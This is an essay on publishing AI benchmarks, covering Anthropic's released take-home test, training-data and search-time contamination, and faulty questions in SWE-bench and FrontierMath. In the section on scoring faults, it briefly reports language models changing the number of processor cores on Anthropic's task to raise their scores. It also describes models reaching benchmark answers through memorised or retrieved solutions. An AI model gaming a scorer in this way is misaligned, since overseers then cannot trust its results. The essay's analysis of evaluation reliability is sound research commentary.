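By January 2026, Anthropic's take-home test no longer worked as a two-hour exam, so the company gave up little by publishing it. But Anthropic also used the exam as an internal benchmark for new models, according to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.5. Once solutions are on the web, a new Claude model may score well because it was trained on them.

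### What a developer gains

Anthropic and OpenAI both hoped to find recruits. Hume writes that Anthropic still needs strong engineers but has to find increasingly creative ways to identify them. OpenAI says finding talent was one of its goals for Parameter Golf, and that the contest helped. Neither company has said how many people it hired as a result.

A published task can reach people whose CVs would never get them an interview, but it becomes less useful for screening applicants as models improve. Claude Fable 5 reached 999 cycles in four hours on its own, so an applicant could now get below 1487 cycles by paying for a good model and letting it run. Anthropic asks applicants to send their code, but the code may not show whether they understand it.

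A hiring test also makes good advertising, because readers easily understand what it means to beat the applicants. When Anthropic announced Opus 4.5, VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here* gave the model's result on the test its own heading and called the exam the company's toughest engineering test. Anthropic had only called it "notoriously difficult". Publishing the test in January brought more coverage, and The Decoder told its readers that they could apply to Anthropic by beating Claude. But the first headlines appeared two months before the public could try the test, so Anthropic didn't need to publish it to get publicity.

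A developer can publish a whole task without publishing the human scores it compares its model against. Anthropic's publication let outsiders judge how plausible Claude's scores are, but the headlines were about job candidates, and Anthropic has released almost none of their scores.

A public challenge also attracts people who would never have applied for a job. About 1,000 candidates took the original test, and presumably nearly all of them wanted to work at Anthropic. Paradigm's leaderboard has had 667 players, some of whom probably took part only because they enjoy puzzles. Since the leaderboard doesn't record who used AI, it mostly shows what this wider group can do with a model's help.

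Researchers can still use a test that has failed as an exam. Qu and colleagues included Anthropic's task among the stress tests for their automated search. Their set-up also shows how a published reference score can go out of date. In April 2026 it gave the best known result as about 1,363 cycles, although a forum user had reported a leaderboard score of 1,000 in January. A program that takes *c* cycles gets

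score = (147,734 − *c*) / (147,734 − 1,363).

On this scale, Claude Opus 4's 2164 cycles would score about 0.995 and Opus 4.5's 1487 about 0.999. Nearly all the difficult work falls in the top half a percent of the scale, so it would barely affect an average with scores from other tasks.

### What entrants give

Entrants work unpaid unless Anthropic hires them. The former applicant who reported 1,112 cycles had spent a week of evenings on the test. If that was 15 hours, the work would have cost $2,250 at the $150 an hour that METR used to price human work on the NanoGPT speedrun. Job applicants usually aren't paid for take-home tests either, but Anthropic's take-home test had a time limit. Parameter Golf's entrants, by contrast, shared $1 million of sponsored computing, an average of just under $1,000 each.

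Some entrants find the work worthwhile in itself. *Optimizing a Kernel from 147,734 to 2,333 Cycles* describes using the task to learn a subject from scratch, with no expectation of a job offer. Entrants who do want an offer face worse terms, because Anthropic warns that new models may change which scores impress it and doesn't promise to keep its notes up to date. An entrant could spend weeks getting from 1,600 cycles to 1,450, then find that the company now expects 1,000.

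Entrants can't tell how near they are to the secret human record, and they have to trust that it exists. Anthropic could prove that it exists while keeping the record-setting program secret during the challenge. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the program now and the program itself once the challenge is over, so that anyone could check that the two match.

### How publication wears out a test

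A published test starts to lose its value when solutions spread. Anthropic asked people not to share theirs, but some did. Even a slow solution can reveal almost as much as a fast one. *Optimizing a Kernel from 147,734 to 2,333 Cycles* describes a fairly slow program, but it explains both the preloading of nodes near the top of the tree and the shortcuts in the hash that much faster solutions rely on.

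Developers may then collect these posts with the rest of the web and train models on them. They usually filter the text for quality first, which can make contamination worse because test questions tend to look like high-quality text. If a filter keeps a fraction *f* of all documents but always keeps a test question, that question becomes 1/*f* times as common in the training data. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English language models, compared four filters. With one, keeping the top 5% of documents would make a leaked question about 20 times as likely to turn up in training. The project's own filter didn't noticeably favour test questions, so developers can reduce this risk through their choice of filter.

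How much a model gains from training on a published test varies widely. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models on test material. With intensive training, the reported gains in accuracy ranged from 1.9% to 78.7%. The models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed, so a general check of their language ability wouldn't have revealed the contamination.

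A model that never trained on a test's answers may still look them up during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines agents that find a test's questions or answers while searching the web for evidence. Earlier researchers looked for this by checking for web addresses from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and test data. The paper argues that this check is too coarse, because agents may find anything from a description of the test to the exact answers. For Anthropic's task, agents could still find the blog posts even if the official code were blocked.

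Developers can also make a test less informative by running it often, even if they never see the answers. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a model on a test with 100 questions, and each version has a 50% chance of getting any question right. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of five points. If the scores are independent, the expected best score is about 57.7%, so a developer that reports only that score will overstate the model's ability by nearly eight points on average.

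Software builders can tune their harnesses in the same way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported results on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3. One entry in May 2026 scored 5.2% for $2,912, and another in July scored 100.0% for $2,986. Better models may explain some of the difference, but builders who already know the rules of the games can also put much of the solution into the harness. In April, ARC Prize itself posted a score of 95.3% for a harness with "maximum human intelligence" built in.

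Eventually the test ranks models in the wrong order, because some have been trained on more of it than others. If model A can solve 60% of new problems and model B only 55%, but B has memorised a fifth of the test, B will score 20% + 0.8 × 55% = 64% and rank above A.

If a model copies a program from a blog, the cycle count is still accurate, but it is no longer good evidence that the model could have found the method itself.

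### Faulty questions

Leaked questions and faulty questions are separate problems, and a test can have one without the other. Contamination raises the scores of models trained on the test material. A wrong answer key usually lowers all models' scores, while a check that is too lenient raises them.

OpenAI and Epoch AI found large numbers of faulty questions in three important benchmarks in 2026. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February and reported on its recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in July. Both consist of real programming tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the corrections to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that is almost entirely private.

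| Benchmark | Problems checked | Faulty problems | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 82 | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, after an automatic screen | 200 in the agent-assisted review, 249 in the engineers' review | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| FrontierMath | All 350, as far as is known | 147 | Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12 |

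OpenAI intended SWE-bench Verified to be a clean version of an older benchmark. It had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, then selected 500. For the audit, OpenAI took the problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. In 35.5% of these problems, the tests required unnecessary details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

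OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the other 362. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If solving them requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

These faults also increased the advantage a model could get from contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly when the software's developers had added it. A model without that information could have written a good solution and still failed the tests.

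The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, so a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only about 70%. At least ten points of the 80.3% must therefore have come from broken tasks. Tests that accept incomplete solutions explain some of this, but the engineers found that fault in only 9.4% of tasks, and the agent-assisted review found it in 4.1%. Models probably also guessed or remembered some requirements that the instructions left out. In February, OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

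Early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were far too low. When Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath*, second reviews of a random sample of problems had found errors in about 5%. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) used 10% as a cautious estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

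Errors in the test's problems undermine an earlier conclusion about what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that models had solved 57% of the private problems in the three lower tiers at least once. It guessed that repeated runs would raise this to at most 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it considered the remaining 20% too hard for the models of the time. But 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers turned out to need correction or removal. That left 57% sound, the same as the share that models had solved. The match is partly a coincidence, because a model can sometimes get the expected answer to a faulty question. Still, many of the problems that seemed too hard for models may have had incorrect answer keys.

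Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, but the rankings were similar. The faulty questions had therefore distorted the benchmark's measure of models' abilities more than its ranking of them. Contamination can easily distort the ranking more, because it helps some models more than others.

### Whether openness exposes faults sooner

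These cases don't show that openness exposes faults much sooner. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and published its audit 18 months later. FrontierMath, whose problems are nearly all private, had its big correction 19 months after it was announced. Epoch AI already had experts review the problems and paid people for reporting errors, but the actual error rate was several times its estimate.

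Both organisations probably found so many faults in 2026 because models had become good enough to help look for them. OpenAI gave Codex the code behind each suspicious task in SWE-bench Pro so that it could run the tests and study how models had failed. At Epoch AI, an AI-assisted review flagged the faults before people checked them. High scores also give developers a reason to investigate. When a model scores 80%, people start to wonder whether the tasks it failed are faulty, which they are less likely to do when it scores 20%.

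Publishing a test is more clearly useful for finding faults in scoring software. Qu and colleagues had to fix several inherited scoring programs, including one that gave points to invalid schedules and another that ignored failures, and they could do so because they had the code. On Anthropic's task, language models changed the number of processor cores on the first day, and the company had added a warning by that evening. Hundreds of people trying to get a better score will quickly find the faults in a weak scorer, but far fewer can find a wrong answer to a research-level mathematics problem, even if it is public.

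The main advantage of publishing a test is that anyone can check it without waiting for its owner to investigate. If Epoch AI hadn't reviewed FrontierMath, outsiders could have checked only the few published problems. OpenAI had more access, but its 2026 audits covered coding tests, and it doesn't appear to have published an audit of FrontierMath.

### What the remedies cost

A held-out test protects against contamination only if the people who hold it keep it away from developers. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath questions, and Besiroglu and colleagues report that OpenAI had access to all the problem statements and all but 50 of the solutions, which were withheld. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post, worried that OpenAI could run the test whenever it liked and use the scores to improve its models faster. OpenAI could do this without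 ever training a model on the questions. Testing a model on its developer's servers also requires sending the questions there, so every such evaluation carries some risk of a leak.

Marker strings, also called canary strings, take less effort. A test's maintainers put a unique string in the files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. If a model reproduces the string, it was probably trained on the files. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a developer who wants a better score can ignore the marker. Markers also don't help developers filter out blog posts about the test, because people who explain a solution in their own words have no reason to copy the string.

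A model may remember a marker string imperfectly, so *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, accepts near matches to its 28-character marker. It measures similarity as one minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer string, so one wrong character gives 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96. The maintainers put the same marker in the public files and the private questions, so a model that reproduces it proves a leak of the private questions only if its developer never had access to the public files. Few developers could show that, because most collect data from the public web. Separate markers would make the source of a leak much clearer.

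Newly written problems avoid these difficulties, but somebody has to write them and make sure they are as hard as the old ones. Programming contests do this for each event, and First Proof did it for mathematics. Paradigm's random inputs for Anthropic's task don't count as new problems, because the same method still works on them. If the task itself changed, a few people and models would have to do both versions to make the scores comparable.

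Unsolved problems have no answers to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 significant problems that were still open in August 2026. The organisers have written them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. But a low score is hard to interpret, because nobody knows which problems are within reach. Each problem also loses most of its value for testing once someone publishes a proof.

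Developers lose almost nothing except time by waiting to publish a test. Anthropic kept its test secret while candidates were taking it and published it after finding a replacement. But the claim that Opus 4.5 had beaten every candidate came out two months before the test did. Developers who want people to believe such a claim should publish the test at the same time or have an outsider check the claim first.

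An outside scorer can check a result without publishing the questions, but this costs money and still requires trust. ARC Prize runs community entries itself only on the semi-private sets of its first two benchmarks, and one of those entries lists a cost of $40,000. ARC Prize verifies self-reported scores only in extraordinary cases. Epoch AI is in a more awkward position because it scores OpenAI's models on a benchmark that OpenAI paid for. Some tests also need human judges. For OpenAI's GDPVal, experts write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results, a process OpenAI describes as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

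### Whether to publish

Publishing a test that is still in use gives future candidates or models time to prepare. Publishing an old version does much less harm if new ones are easy to make. If solutions are already public, keeping the questions from honest users achieves little.

Publishing its old test seems to have been worthwhile for Anthropic. The company had stopped using it as an exam and had a replacement. It didn't release any solutions, although it must have expected some to appear, and by the middle of February they had. New versions can be made, but a person has to change the problem without making it trivial. Anthropic lost an uncontaminated internal benchmark and gained attention, applicants and a large group of people willing to test its claim that the best humans were still ahead.

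Anthropic would lose more by publishing the replacement, a puzzle test it was still using when it released the old one. It doesn't appear to have released any of the puzzles or their solutions since. Hume can write more, but he designed the puzzles to be unlike anything in a model's training data. If they were published, people would post write-ups and practice versions, which might end up in the next model's training data. Candidates who had practised would also have an advantage over equally able people who hadn't.

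The best argument for publishing is that if a developer asks the public to believe its model is better than skilled people, it should also release the test, the answers and the human results. Such claims affect what people study and whom companies hire. Anthropic had little further private use for its old test, but once it was published, outsiders found that 1363 cycles was far from the limit and that later models could do much better.

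The best argument for secrecy is that a developer can release a secret test later but can't take back a published one. A short test that still separates strong engineers from models is hard to design, as Hume's failed attempt showed, and losing one could delay hiring. A stable private test also lets a developer compare this year's models with last year's, which is difficult if the questions have to change after every release.

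Keeping the replacement test secret makes more sense than publishing it, as long as Anthropic uses it for hiring. But the company could make its claim much easier to check without releasing the whole test. It could publish one puzzle it no longer needs, with scores from Claude and several people. An outside scorer could also run each new model on the private puzzles and publish only the model's results and the median and spread of candidates' scores.
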